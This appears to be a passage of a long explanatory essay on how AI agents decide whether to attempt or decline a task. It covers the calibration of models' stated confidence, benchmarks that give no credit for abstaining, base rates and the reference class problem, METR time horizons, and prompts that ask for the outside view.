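Kumaran and colleagues also asked each model, in a separate conversation, how likely its phase 1 answer was to be right. This stated confidence correlated only weakly (0.32 to 0.43) with the confidence they had computed from the model's probabilities. It was also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for the computed confidence. Yet stated confidence helped predict abstention in all four models even after the researchers accounted for computed confidence. Gemma's internal activity just before it answered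 still predicted later abstentions (AUROC 0.77) after they accounted for both measures. A model's stated confidence therefore reflects only part of what guides its decision.

The timing of the measurement also matters. In phase 4, the model's support for its best answer had a correlation of −0.91 with abstaining, and the instructed threshold explained almost nothing further, so the measured support already reflected the decision. Part of the correlation is arithmetic, because support for abstaining reduces the support left for the answers. The result is still a reason to distrust any estimate collected at the same time as the choice, including the percentages in the contract experiment.

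Hidden beliefs could justify the RiskEval models' decisions to answer at a penalty of 100 only if a model was more than 99% sure of nearly every question on an exam where it got most of them wrong. Its beliefs would then be far less accurate than its stated confidence suggests, and it would lose just as many points. Either way, applying the threshold to the stated confidence recovered most of the loss for most of the models, so the stated confidence contained useful information that the models' decisions didn't reflect.

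That makes choice error the easier of the two for an owner to fix. The company with the broken login service can ask its agent for a percentage, compute t from its own costs, and have a line of code accept or refuse the job. The agent never has to reason about the stakes. This method fails only when the agent's estimates are poor, as Gemini 2.5 Flash's were.

### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* offers an explanation for why models answer regardless of the stakes. Most tests of language models mark an answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". In the threshold formula, L and c are then both zero, so t is zero and any chance of being right is worth taking.

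Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The model that admits it doesn't know the other 40 scores 60, and the model that guesses scores about 64. If each wrong answer lost a point, the guesser would score about 28. Developers who train and select models on scores without a penalty will therefore keep choosing the guesser.

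Kalai and his co-authors reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. One of the nine is Humanity's Last Exam, the source of RiskEval's hardest questions. Another is SWE-bench, the original set of software repairs behind the coding tests described above, which grades a patch only on whether it passes its tests. A coding agent that declines a hopeless repair gets the same zero as one that spends an hour on it and breaks something. Kalai and his co-authors argue that adding more hallucination tests won't help much while the main leaderboards reward guessing, and they want existing benchmarks to adopt the confidence targets and matching penalties described earlier. Testers could then compare a model's accuracy and error rates at different targets and see whether it becomes more selective as the target rises.

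RiskEval is close to that test, and the models failed it. Announcing a penalty in the prompt evidently isn't enough, at least for models whose developers never trained them on varying penalties. The paper doesn't establish whether such training would work, because its argument is based on incentives, not on a comparison of models trained under different scoring rules. There is also some evidence that models don't have a fixed habit of guessing. Developers judge the four models that Kumaran and colleagues analysed by much the same kind of benchmark, yet those models skipped between 27% and 82% of the questions in phase 2, when the prompt included advice to be cautious and a warning that some questions might have no correct answer.

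### Paying for help along the way

An agent working on a task repeatedly faces smaller versions of the decision whether to attempt it, such as whether to pay for a better search before giving up. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a budget and a price list on which a local search cost 18 units, a web search 70 and a deep research tool 260.

On 115 of the questions, only the deep research tool could reach the answer, and doing so took about 322 units of budget in total. The researchers ran GPT-5.4 on these questions with budgets of 202, 370 and 644 units. It used the tool on none at the lowest budget, one at the middle and three at the highest. In most runs it called no tools.

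Another 72 questions needed only a search that used little of the budget. On these, Gemini 2.5 Pro made the opposite mistake from GPT-5.4, which had failed to buy help it needed. As the budget rose from 90 to 480 units, Gemini's unnecessary use of deep research rose from 1.4% of the questions to 19.4%.

One question, with a budget of 480 units, asked which comics brand a 1977 album track refers to (the answer was Marvel). GPT-5.4 spent 228 units on local and web searches, then abstained. Each search used few units, but together they left only 252, eight too few for the deep research tool, which was the one step that would have worked.

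Overall scores can hide this kind of behaviour. Wu and colleagues also ran a scripted policy that always bought deep research and could then read the correct answer. It succeeded on 76% of all 304 tasks, but on only 12% of a group of 82, made up of the 72 questions that needed only a cheap search and ten that had no supported answer. The researchers therefore also score each agent by the worse of its results on that group and on the other 222 tasks, most of which called for spending more. The three agents that worked from the price list scored between 3.6% and 7.3% on this measure.

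It isn't yet clear which of these failures come from wrong estimates and which come from poor choices despite accurate estimates. Wu and colleagues call it a selection error when an agent picks the wrong kind of action, but nobody asked GPT-5.4 how likely deep research was to find the answer. A record of how often the tool had worked on similar questions might have corrected a mistaken estimate of 5%, but it would have added nothing if the model's estimate was already 80%.

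## Which base rate an agent should use, and how much weight to give it

A line of code that compares an agent's percentage with t prevents choice errors, but it leaves the company relying entirely on the percentage. An obvious way to improve that number is to start from the success rate of similar past tasks. The case for doing so has four premises:

1. The agent's own estimates are poor at telling the tasks it will finish from the tasks it will fail.
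2. There is a class of similar tasks whose success rate somebody knows.
3. That rate still holds for this agent and this kind of task.
4. A wrong attempt costs more than anyone learns from it.

If all four are true, the agent should begin with the base rate, let the details of the task move its estimate only a little, and decline when the result is below t. Call this anchoring on the base rate. (Psychologists also use "anchoring" for a bias, the pull of an initial number on later guesses. Here the agent does it on purpose.)

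How well agents estimate their own chances of success depends on the work. Agents ranked their chances poorly before hard software repairs, but fairly well a few steps into simulated household tasks. So the weight given to the base rate has to be worked out separately for each agent and kind of task.

### How far to move from the base rate

Kahneman and Tversky's *Intuitive Prediction* (1977, published as an article in 1979) sets out a procedure for choosing a base rate and deciding how much weight to give it. In their example, an editor reads the manuscript of a novel and likes it better than 19 out of 20 similar books. If asked to forecast its sales, the editor will probably place it in the top 5%. That forecast matches the strength of the impression but doesn't account for how unpredictable book sales are. If editors' impressions had nothing to do with sales, the best forecast for every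 manuscript would be the average.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a reference class for which the results are known or can be estimated.
2. Find the average result in that class and how widely the results vary.
3. Make an intuitive estimate from the details of the case.
4. Judge how well such estimates predict results, as a correlation ρ, where 0 means not at all and 1 means perfectly.
5. Move the intuitive estimate towards the class average until only the fraction ρ of the original distance remains.

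With b for the class average and q for the intuitive estimate, the last step is

corrected estimate = b + ρ(q − b)

Experts without records of their past forecasts can estimate ρ, the correlation between their forecasts and the outcomes, by asking how often they would correctly say which of two books will sell more. If they would be right about a share P of pairs, 2P − 1 is a rough substitute for ρ. For example, if an editor would get 80% of pairs right, 2P − 1 is 0.6. If the editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies and similar books sell 4,000 on average, the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800. For tasks that either pass or fail, P is the AUROC, so GPT-5.2-Codex's AUROC of 0.62 before starting a repair gives a 2P − 1 of 0.24.

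Kahneman and Tversky offered the procedure as a suggestion and said that nobody had evaluated it systematically. It also assumes that the expert's estimates are too extreme but correct on average, which is often untrue of AI agents' estimates. If an agent's estimates average 0.75 on tasks that succeed 35% of the time, and ρ is 0.3, the formula lowers the average estimate only to 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.47, which is still 12 percentage points too high.

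The fix is to measure each estimate from the agent's own average, m:

corrected estimate = b + k(q − m)

Here k is the slope of outcomes on estimates, meaning how many points the success rate rises for each one-point rise in the estimate. An owner can calculate it from past results. If half the tasks got an estimate of 0.65 and succeeded 32% of the time, and the other half got 0.85 and succeeded 38% of the time, then the success rate rose 6 points for a 20-point rise in the estimate, so k is 0.3.

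Suppose the agent gives a new repair a 95% chance of success, 20 points above its average estimate. With k = 0.3, the corrected estimate is 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.41. With k = 1, it is 0.55, the same as subtracting the agent's average overconfidence of 0.40. On the dollar contract, an attempt with a 0.41 chance of success loses 18 cents on average, and one with a 0.55 chance gains 10 cents. The agent should attempt the repair only if k is above 0.75. The 1977 formula with ρ = 0.3 gives 0.53, so an agent using it would attempt the repair and lose money on average if the true slope k were 0.3.

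An agent with a low AUROC can still have a high k, because k also depends on how widely the agent spreads its estimates. Suppose another agent estimates a 0.70 chance of success for half its tasks and 0.80 for the rest, and succeeds on 30% and 40% of them, respectively. Its k is 1, but its AUROC is 0.55, hardly better than the 0.53 of the agent with a k of 0.3. A low AUROC does limit how far the corrected estimates can range. For a base rate of 0.35 and an AUROC of 0.62, again assuming bell curves, they typically lie about 10 points from the base rate. At an AUROC of 0.84 they typically lie about 27 points from it, so the details of the task deserve much more attention.

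Learning k takes more data than learning b. After 100 tasks, the standard error of a 35% base rate is about 5 points. If the agent's estimates typically lie 15 points from their average, the standard error of k is about 0.3, barely small enough to distinguish a k of 0.3 from a k of 1. After 30 tasks, an owner knows the base rate to within about 9 points but knows almost nothing about k. Starting with a low k and raising it as results come in seems safer when failures are expensive. The straight-line formula can also give impossible probabilities (an estimate of 0.10 with k = 1 becomes −0.30), so anyone with enough data should fit a curve that stays between 0 and 1, as Platt scaling does.

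An expert might object that their estimate already allows for uncertainty. Kahneman and Tversky suggest checking this by asking the expert what share of cases in the class would have impressed them more, and what share turned out better than they are predicting for this one. If the answers are about the same, the expert has only matched the forecast to their impression. Another objection is that corrected forecasts stay near the average and almost never predict an exceptional result. Kahneman and Tversky accept this, but reply that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly calling many others exceptional. If an agent faces a threshold of 0.9, keeping its forecasts near the average means it will decline some repairs it would have finished.

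### One repair, several base rates

All of this takes b as given. But the broken login service belongs to many classes at once, and an agent with a good record of its past work might find these invented figures:

| Class | Past repairs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All the agent's repairs | 400 | 62% |
| Repairs that change one file | 150 | 74% |
| Repairs to login code | 50 | 44% |
| Errors that come and go | 30 | 30% |
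| Repairs to this company's code | 9 | 67% |

On the dollar contract, the agent should accept the job according to three of these rates and decline it according to the other two.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it affects every account of probability informative enough to guide a decision, although many philosophers limit it to accounts that define probability as a frequency. Part of his answer is to treat every probability as conditional on something. The chance of success given that this is a login repair and the chance given that it changes one file can then both be correct, even if they differ. He concedes that this doesn't settle which one to act on.

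An agent usually can't rely only on repairs that share every feature with the present one, because there are hardly any. It may have seen only one intermittent login error in this company's code, and one failure is weak evidence of the success rate. It also can't deduce the rate for a combination of features from the rates for each feature. For example, if 20 of the 50 login repairs changed one file, anywhere from none to all of those 20 could have succeeded, and the rate for login repairs would still be 44%. To estimate the combined rate, the agent has to make an assumption, such as that the two features affect the odds of success independently. It can then start with the odds for all repairs (0.62/0.38 = 1.63), multiply by 0.48 for login code and by 1.74 for a one-file change, and get odds of 1.37, or a 58% chance of success.

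Kahneman and Tversky describe the same trade-off for a novel. The class of all hardcover novels gives plenty of data but mixes very different books. Other books by the same author are a closer match, but there may be few of them, and the new one could fall outside anything the author has done before. They thought books on the same topic might be the best compromise. Statisticians often avoid choosing by blending a narrow class with a broad one:

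blended rate = (s + n₀B) / (n + n₀)

where the narrow class has s successes in n cases, B is the broad rate, and n₀ is the number of cases the broad rate should count for. With n₀ = 20, the 22 successes in 50 login repairs blend with the overall 62% to give (22 + 12.4) / 70 = 49%. The one failed intermittent login error gives 12.4 / 21 = 59%, so it shifts the broad rate by only 3 points. The right n₀ depends on how much classes of this kind really differ from each other, which a long record can show.

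Choosing a reference class still takes judgement. Collins, in *The outside view*, quotes a 2003 article in which Lovallo and Kahneman concede that identifying the right class takes "both art and science". *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical methods can greatly reduce the problem across many predictions, although they can't solve it for a single case. An owner who makes thousands of predictions can list several hundred classes and adjust the agent's estimates until they match results on average within each one, including where the classes overlap enough to matter. Requiring a match in every conceivable class is impractical, because no finite amount of data could confirm it.

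Sometimes an agent seems to have no relevant record only because of how the question is framed. The costs of development projects in different technologies are hard to compare, but Kahneman and Tversky point out that their percentage budget overruns are much easier to compare. Likewise, an agent that has never repaired a login service might ask how often its patches pass tests it couldn't see.

### Human hours as a reference class

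The most developed base rates for AI agents sort tasks by how long they take a person. METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI systems, times professionals on software tasks and then runs agents on the same tasks. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the curve behind METR's main results. With p for the chance of success and H for the human time,

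log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(H)

The parameter α reflects the agent's ability, and β is how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. The horizons at two success rates determine the whole curve. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists horizons for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, of about 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%. These two points imply that each doubling in task length cuts the odds of success by about a third. The base rate is then about 66% for a repair that would take an engineer four hours, and about 33% for one that would take 40 hours.

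The curve also converts stakes into a length limit. For a reward of a dollar and no running costs:

| Loss on failure | Threshold t | Longest task worth attempting |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.5 | 12 hours |
| $4 | 0.8 | 70 minutes |
| $9 | 0.9 | 18 minutes |

The usually reported 50% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, is the right limit only when a failure would do as much harm as a success would do good. If a failure would block a company's logins for an afternoon, the company should give the agent only much shorter tasks.

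The 18-minute figure is shaky because, for tasks of about that length, knowing how long a task takes a person hardly helps to predict whether an agent will finish it. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without that assumption, estimating the relationship from the data instead. They found that difficulty rose steadily with human time for long tasks but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

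The human times are uncertain too. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable measurements, so it used an expert's estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, estimated that a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3. If the slope stayed the same, the four-hour repair's base rate could be anywhere from 54% to 76%. Counting the people who tried a task and failed would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. The speed of improvement is more robust, with doubling times changing by less than 10% in every variation.

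Even a perfect time-horizon curve describes only the tasks used to build it. When METR (2026) revised its task suite in January, it noted the importance of defining which tasks the horizon is supposed to cover. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an updated assessment for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

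The update also included work that calls for judgement, and the models did much worse on it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. A login repair with clear tests is similar to the tasks used to build METR's curve. Redesigning the login system to annoy customers less might take an engineer as long, but a model's chance of success could be far lower.

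### Borrowing a rate from the wrong class

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure how much the kind of task METR uses differs from everyday research work. He compared 80% horizons on METR's scale, extrapolated from other benchmark scores, with the horizons that OpenAI and Google reported for their internal work. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If the chance of success on office work fell with task length at the same rate as in Opus 4.6's curve, a horizon 33 times shorter would reduce an 80% chance to 33%. Naam is arguing against forecasts of very rapid progress, and his METR-scale figures are projections, so the exact ratios should be treated with some caution. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) supports the direction of his result. It tested six models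 on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI and found that none met its standard for an employee.

Agents may use the wrong reference class when they forecast how long a task will take. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models to estimate how long they would take on 68 tasks, such as writing code or summarising text, then timed them. He reports that the two leading models overestimated, with a median ratio of estimated to actual time of 6.1 for GPT-5 and 3.6 for GPT-4o. They predicted tens of seconds or minutes for work that often took a few seconds.

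Garikaparthi's explanation is that a model can learn from its training text how long people take, but has no access to its own speed, which depends on hardware and server load. GPT-5's estimates also seemed to depend on how hard a task sounded. He picked 11 pairs in which the task labelled harder was quicker, and GPT-5 identified the slower task in only two. But borrowing human durations doesn't explain the estimates of all four models. The two small open models underestimated, with median ratios of estimated to real time of 0.55 and 0.78, and their estimates had no clear relation to the real times.

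AgentTime, published in October 2026, tested newer agents on longer work. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko collected forecasts for 222 tasks and compared them with separate runs that had no time limit:

| Agent | Forecasts that were too high | Median forecast | Median running time | Typical miss, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 15 min | 6 min | 3.8 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 15 min | 10 min | 2.9 times |
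| Fable 5.1 | 63% | 15 min | 13 min | 2.6 times |

Forecasts rose almost in proportion to the real running times, so the identical medians don't mean that every agent gives the same stock answer. Sol's error is mostly a constant factor. Its forecasts were about three times too long on average, so dividing them by three would remove most of the bias but leave the scatter.

In a preliminary study, the researchers also asked the agents how long a skilled professional would take. Fable 5 estimated that the professional would take about four times as long as it would, and Sol estimated about three times as long. So these agents weren't simply reporting human durations as their own. They may start from a human figure and shorten it too little, though the experiments can't settle this. Such an error would resemble what Kahneman and Tversky saw in planners who add a margin for delays but stay too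 close to their first number.

A bad time forecast can change the attempt decision even when q is accurate, because running time is part of c. Suppose computing costs 2 cents a minute on the dollar contract. A job that takes Sol 6 minutes costs 12 cents, so t is 0.56. If Sol expects the job to take 15 minutes, it calculates a cost of 30 cents and a t of 0.65, and turns down a job with a 60% chance of success that it should have accepted.

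### When the rate is out of date

A base rate for AI agents can become outdated within months. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an agent's work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the benchmark in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

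A project that earns $4 if it succeeds and loses $1 if it fails has a t of 0.2. At the old rate, an attempt loses about 88 cents on average, so the agent should decline. At the new rate, an attempt gains about $1.07 on average. An agent that still relied on the 2025 figure would turn down every such project and miss an average gain of more than a dollar each time.

The newer number also has a reference class problem, because it comes from one model working at high effort. Anthropic's comparison gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and at that rate an attempt is worth only 5 cents before computing costs. "AI agents in November 2026" is therefore too broad a reference class for this decision.

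A smaller improvement between models can also change the decision when the base rate is close to the threshold. On METR's curve, the four-hour repair has a base rate of about 54% for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and 66% for Opus 4.6, released less than three months later. With 20 cents of running costs on the dollar contract, the threshold t is 0.6, so the company should refuse the repair with the old model and accept it with the new one.

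Projecting the trend forward helps, but the projection can still be wrong. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a forecast she made in mid-January, when the longest 50% horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised her central estimate to 24 hours in case progress had sped up. By early March the longest horizon was already about 12 hours, and she considered her forecast much too conservative, although she stressed how uncertain the new measurement was.

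A better remedy is to collect fresh results, and only a few are needed. Suppose an owner has records of 200 attempts by last year's model, with 5 successes, and 20 by the current model, with 8. Pooling them gives a success rate of 13 out of 220, or 6%, so the agent declines projects that need at least a 20% chance of success to be worth attempting. The pooled rate is more precise than one based on the recent attempts alone, but it mostly reflects a model the owner no longer uses. The 20 recent attempts give a rate of 40%, with a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way, which makes the same projects look worth attempting.

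### When a failed attempt is worth its cost

Someone had to make those 20 attempts. An agent that declines every task because of its old base rate adds nothing to its record, so the rate never changes and the agent keeps declining. This is the main weakness in the claim that the loss from a wrong attempt outweighs what the agent learns from it.

Suppose the login service is the first of several repairs of a new kind, and the agent is equally likely to be able to fix 20% or 70% of them. Its chance on the first one is 45%, and on the dollar contract that attempt loses 10 cents on average. If it succeeds, the 70% rate is probably the right one, and its chance on the next repair rises to 59%, for an average profit of about 18 cents. If it fails, the chance drops to 34% and the agent stops. Since success happens 45% of the time, the information is worth about 8 cents for each later repair. The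 first attempt is therefore worth making if two more repairs will follow, but not if only one will.

With a loss of $9, however, the threshold is 0.9, so the agent should decline even if it can fix 70% of the repairs. No result of the first attempt would change what it does next, so the information from that attempt isn't worth paying for.

People learn to forecast well from repeated attempts with prompt results. Kahneman and Tversky cite studies in which weather forecasters gave ranges for the next day's temperature, and the real temperature fell outside those ranges about as often as the forecasters said it would. In most other fields, people who gave ranges that should have missed 2% of the time missed more than 25% of the time. The weather forecasters had seen similar weather patterns many times and found out the next day what each one led to.

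A company can get much of this benefit without risking its customers' logins by letting the agent attempt the repair on a copy of the service, paying only for the computing time. This works well when tests can show whether the job succeeded, but less well when failures appear only in live use. Someone also has to save the results so that the agent's next run can use them.

### Objections to the outside view

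Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010) that people apply the outside view to cases its evidence doesn't cover. The experiments supporting it mostly concern tasks like students' assignments, where the new case resembles the old ones about as closely as the old ones resemble each other. When something works in a new way, only loose analogies are available. Each side in a dispute can then pick the class that supports its view and call the other side biased for looking at details. In such cases he prefers to reason about causes and draw modest conclusions.

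The Remote Labor Index is a good example for Yudkowsky's argument. Somebody who knew how much the models had improved since 2025 had a reason to reject the 2.5% that the old record could not have supplied. But it takes a small batch of test projects, not just the knowledge that a model is better, to show whether it will succeed on 10% of projects or 40%. Testers can run a new model repeatedly before anyone has to rely on it, which isn't possible with many of the novel events Yudkowsky has in mind.

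In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, objects that people apply the term to trend extrapolation, deference to experts, loose analogy and even distrust of strange conclusions. The evidence for reference class forecasting doesn't automatically support any of these. He recommends naming the specific method instead. That is useful here because Cotra's projection from METR's trend and a count of the agent's past login repairs could both be called "outside views", but they fail for different reasons.

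But reasoning from details also has a poor record. Collins describes an experiment in which people chose whether to take a medical treatment after reading its success rate and one patient's story. Only 39% chose a treatment that worked 90% of the time when the story was bad, while 78% chose one that worked 30% of the time when the story was good. An agent free to set the base rate aside whenever a case seems special would be open to most of the same error. Requiring the agent to learn k from its results is a compromise, because it gives the details as much weight as those results justify.

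The stakes often make the choice of reference class irrelevant, even when someone picks the class that suits their argument. The success rates for the login repair ranged from 30% to 74%. If the loss from failure is nine times the reward, the agent should decline at any of these rates, and if the reward is four times the loss, it should accept at any of them. The disagreement matters only when the threshold falls within that range, as the dollar contract's 0.5 does. In that case, the agent can look for information that would separate the classes, such as how many files the repair touches, or try the repair on a copy before committing to the job.

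## Prompts that ask for the outside view

The easiest way to make an agent use a base rate is to tell it to in the prompt. The idea comes from research on people. In *Robust Analogizing and the Outside View*, Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012) asked private equity investors to forecast the return on a current deal, then to recall comparable past deals and their returns. The investors expected a higher return from the current deal than from the comparable ones, and many lowered their forecasts after making the comparison, though the lower forecasts weren't necessarily more accurate.

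Project management offers better evidence on accuracy. *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) used data from real projects to compare the method with standard techniques that work from a project's own plan and progress. Reference class forecasting was the most accurate for both cost and time. But it took its numbers from records of past projects, whereas an agent given a prompt may have to remember a base rate and decide whether to believe it.

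### Three kinds of prompt

For the broken login service, an outside-view prompt might take any of these forms:

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Recall | "Before looking at the details, estimate what share of similar repairs succeed. Start there and adjust." |
| Supplied rate | "You fixed 22 of your last 50 login bugs. Start from 44% and adjust." |
| Warning | "Some of these repairs are impossible. If this is one of them, decline it." |

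A prompt that asks the agent to recall a success rate can only elicit what the model learned in training, which may be the rate for the wrong class of repairs. Supplying the rate avoids this problem if somebody has chosen a suitable reference class. The agent must still decide how far to adjust its estimate, which the correction formula in the previous section would calculate from past results.

The warning contains no rate, so the agent can't tell whether one repair in a hundred or one in two is impossible. It may mainly remind the agent that declining is allowed. That could help with a choice error but gives the agent little reason to change a wrong estimate.

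### Recalling a base rate

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful test of recall prompts, and it concerns world events. Four models answered 100 yes-or-no questions about topics such as elections, share prices and the weather. All the questions resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. The control prompt asked only for a probability, and 37 other prompts added to it or reworded it.

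The base-rate prompt asked for "the historical frequency of similar events" and told the model to adjust from there. A frequency prompt asked in how many of 100 similar cases the event would happen. Another prompt had the model think of several reference classes and weight them by how informative they were. The Bayesian prompt also started from historical data or general knowledge, but then had the model update its probability for each new piece of information.

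The table shows how much each prompt changed the Brier score compared with the control. Negative numbers are improvements, and an asterisk marks a change that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of prompts they tried.

| Prompt | Main analysis | Simpler test |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency in 100 similar cases | −0.014 | −0.019* |
| Base rate first | −0.011 | −0.016* |
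| Several reference classes | −0.004 | −0.009 |
| Caution about overconfidence | 0.000 | −0.004 |
| Bayesian updating | +0.030* | +0.025* |

The base-rate prompt's benefit is therefore uncertain. The simpler test treated about 390 forecasts as independent, although they concerned only 100 questions and several models may misjudge the same question for the same reason. In the main analysis, which allowed for this, the improvement could be due to chance. Even if real, the improvement of 0.011 is small, about 5% of the models' average score of 0.22.

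The Bayesian prompt's harm is much clearer. It made forecasts more extreme, averaging 20 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 13 for the control. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without doing the reasoning. The models may also have counted overlapping evidence more than once. In either case, starting from a base rate didn't prevent errors in the later steps.

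In a second study, the researchers combined the more promising prompts and added two early reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini. No combination reliably improved the forecasts. The base-rate prompt with an instruction to reason step by step did no better than the control in the main analysis.

All of these models date from 2024, and none of the questions were about the models' own work. An agent that greatly overestimates its chance of success has more to gain. If GPT-5.2-Codex had given its true success rate every time on software repairs, its Brier score would have improved by 0.10, about nine times the improvement from the base-rate prompt. But that assumes the agent knows the rate and uses it.

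Newer forecasting systems include the outside view as a standard instruction. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, replayed questions from the prediction market Polymarket to 12 models at a series of past dates. Their prompt contains a step headed "Set the outside view first" and later tells the model to move from its base rate only as far as the evidence justifies. It also gives a formula for turning a historical count into a forecast. If something happened k times in n years, the chance that it happens at least once in the next t years is

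1 − exp(−kt/n)

Three occurrences in 20 years thus give a 14% chance for the coming year.

Research tools improved the forecasts of all 12 models, but the prompts with and without tools both included the outside-view step, so the comparison can't show what that step contributed. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) can't show this either. It describes a forecasting agent trained in the same environment with a prompt modelled on Forecast-Dojo's, and its controlled comparisons varied the agent's training and the evidence it saw. One rival system in the tests keeps a written "base-rate anchor" beside its current forecast, but it differs from the trained agent in several other ways.

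Somebody could measure the step's effect by deleting it and running the questions again. Without research tools, GPT-5.5 cost about 25 cents per forecast, so repeating its 3,188 forecasts would cost about $800.

### Looking for bugs

In the closest test on agents' own work, Kaddour and colleagues asked one reviewer whether a patch was correct after an agent had finished a software repair, and told another to search for bugs, edge cases and gaps before giving an estimate. The second instruction isn't an outside-view prompt, because it has the reviewer look further into the details and includes no base rate. But the comparison does test whether different wording can correct an agent's optimism.

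In one case, a patch had to make a library catalogue return a new identifier. The ordinary reviewer saw a plausible one-line addition and estimated an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer followed the data further, noticed that later code would leave the identifier out, and estimated 25%. The patch failed. The bug-finding prompt helped less on the failed login patch, where it lowered the estimate only from 92% to 85%.

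Across 100 repairs, the bug-finding prompt reduced average overconfidence from 39 to 26 percentage points for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 55 to 40 for Gemini 3 Pro, and from 34 to 20 for Claude Opus 4.5. It also raised the cost of a review from 23 to 52 cents. The review came after the attempt, whereas an agent deciding whether to accept a job has no patch to check for bugs.

### Shift and signal

A prompt can lower an agent's estimates in two ways. It may reduce every estimate by about the same amount, which is a shift, or it may reduce the estimates more for tasks that will fail, which adds signal that helps distinguish failures from successes. Both improve calibration when an agent is overconfident, but a uniform shift doesn't change the ranking of the tasks.

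Kaddour and colleagues separated the two by comparing how far the estimates fell for patches that passed and for patches that failed:

| Model | Fall for successes | Fall for failures | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, bug-finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 | 0.64 |

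The prompt shifted GPT's estimates and changed little else. Platt scaling, the statistical rescaling described earlier, corrected them far better, with a calibration error of 0.01 compared with the prompt's 0.30. The comparison was uneven because the rescaling used the actual results and the prompt didn't. But an owner who has such results can rescale the ordinary estimates and skip the longer review.

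The prompt may have made Gemini's and Claude's estimates better at separating successes from failures. Their estimates fell further for the failures than for the successes, and their AUROC rose. However, with only 22 successes for Gemini and 27 for Claude, neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09).

GPT's estimates still averaged about 61% after the bug-finding prompt. If it estimated 61% for every repair, it would still accept all of them on the dollar contract.

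A prompt can also shift an agent's estimate in the wrong direction. An agent that correctly estimates a 60% chance of success should accept the dollar contract, but it will decline if a prompt lowers its estimate to 48%. The usual advice to allow more time for a job, which is meant for people, would worsen the running-time forecasts that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko collected from agents, because most of those forecasts were already too long.

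### Warning that a task may be impossible

An impossible task should be the easiest kind to decline. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, gave four models 50 planning puzzles, ten of which had no solution. In one type of unsolvable puzzle, the models had to deliver parcels in a city after the researchers had removed its only truck. In the prompts, the researchers explained how to report an unsolvable puzzle but not how many there were.

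The models recognised an unsolvable puzzle in only 32 of 360 runs, or 9%. They called a solvable puzzle unsolvable in just one of 1,440 runs. Even the 9% figure overstates how well they recognised unsolvable puzzles. When the models had to write a whole plan before acting, 13 of their 22 correct refusals were for a single puzzle, in which a robot had no way to pick anything up.

Declining more often would have helped the weaker models. GPT-4o-mini, with the plainest prompt, got 6 of the 50 puzzles right. If it had answered "unsolvable" every time, it would have got 10. A model given its own success rate and the share of impossible puzzles could have calculated this, but the prompts included neither number.

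It's hard to tell whether the warning had any effect, because every prompt included the option to call a puzzle unsolvable, which left nothing to compare against. The instructions for written plans also told models to "make the safest progress" if unsure, which could have encouraged them to produce a plan anyway. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues deliberately chose older models that don't reason at length before answering, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

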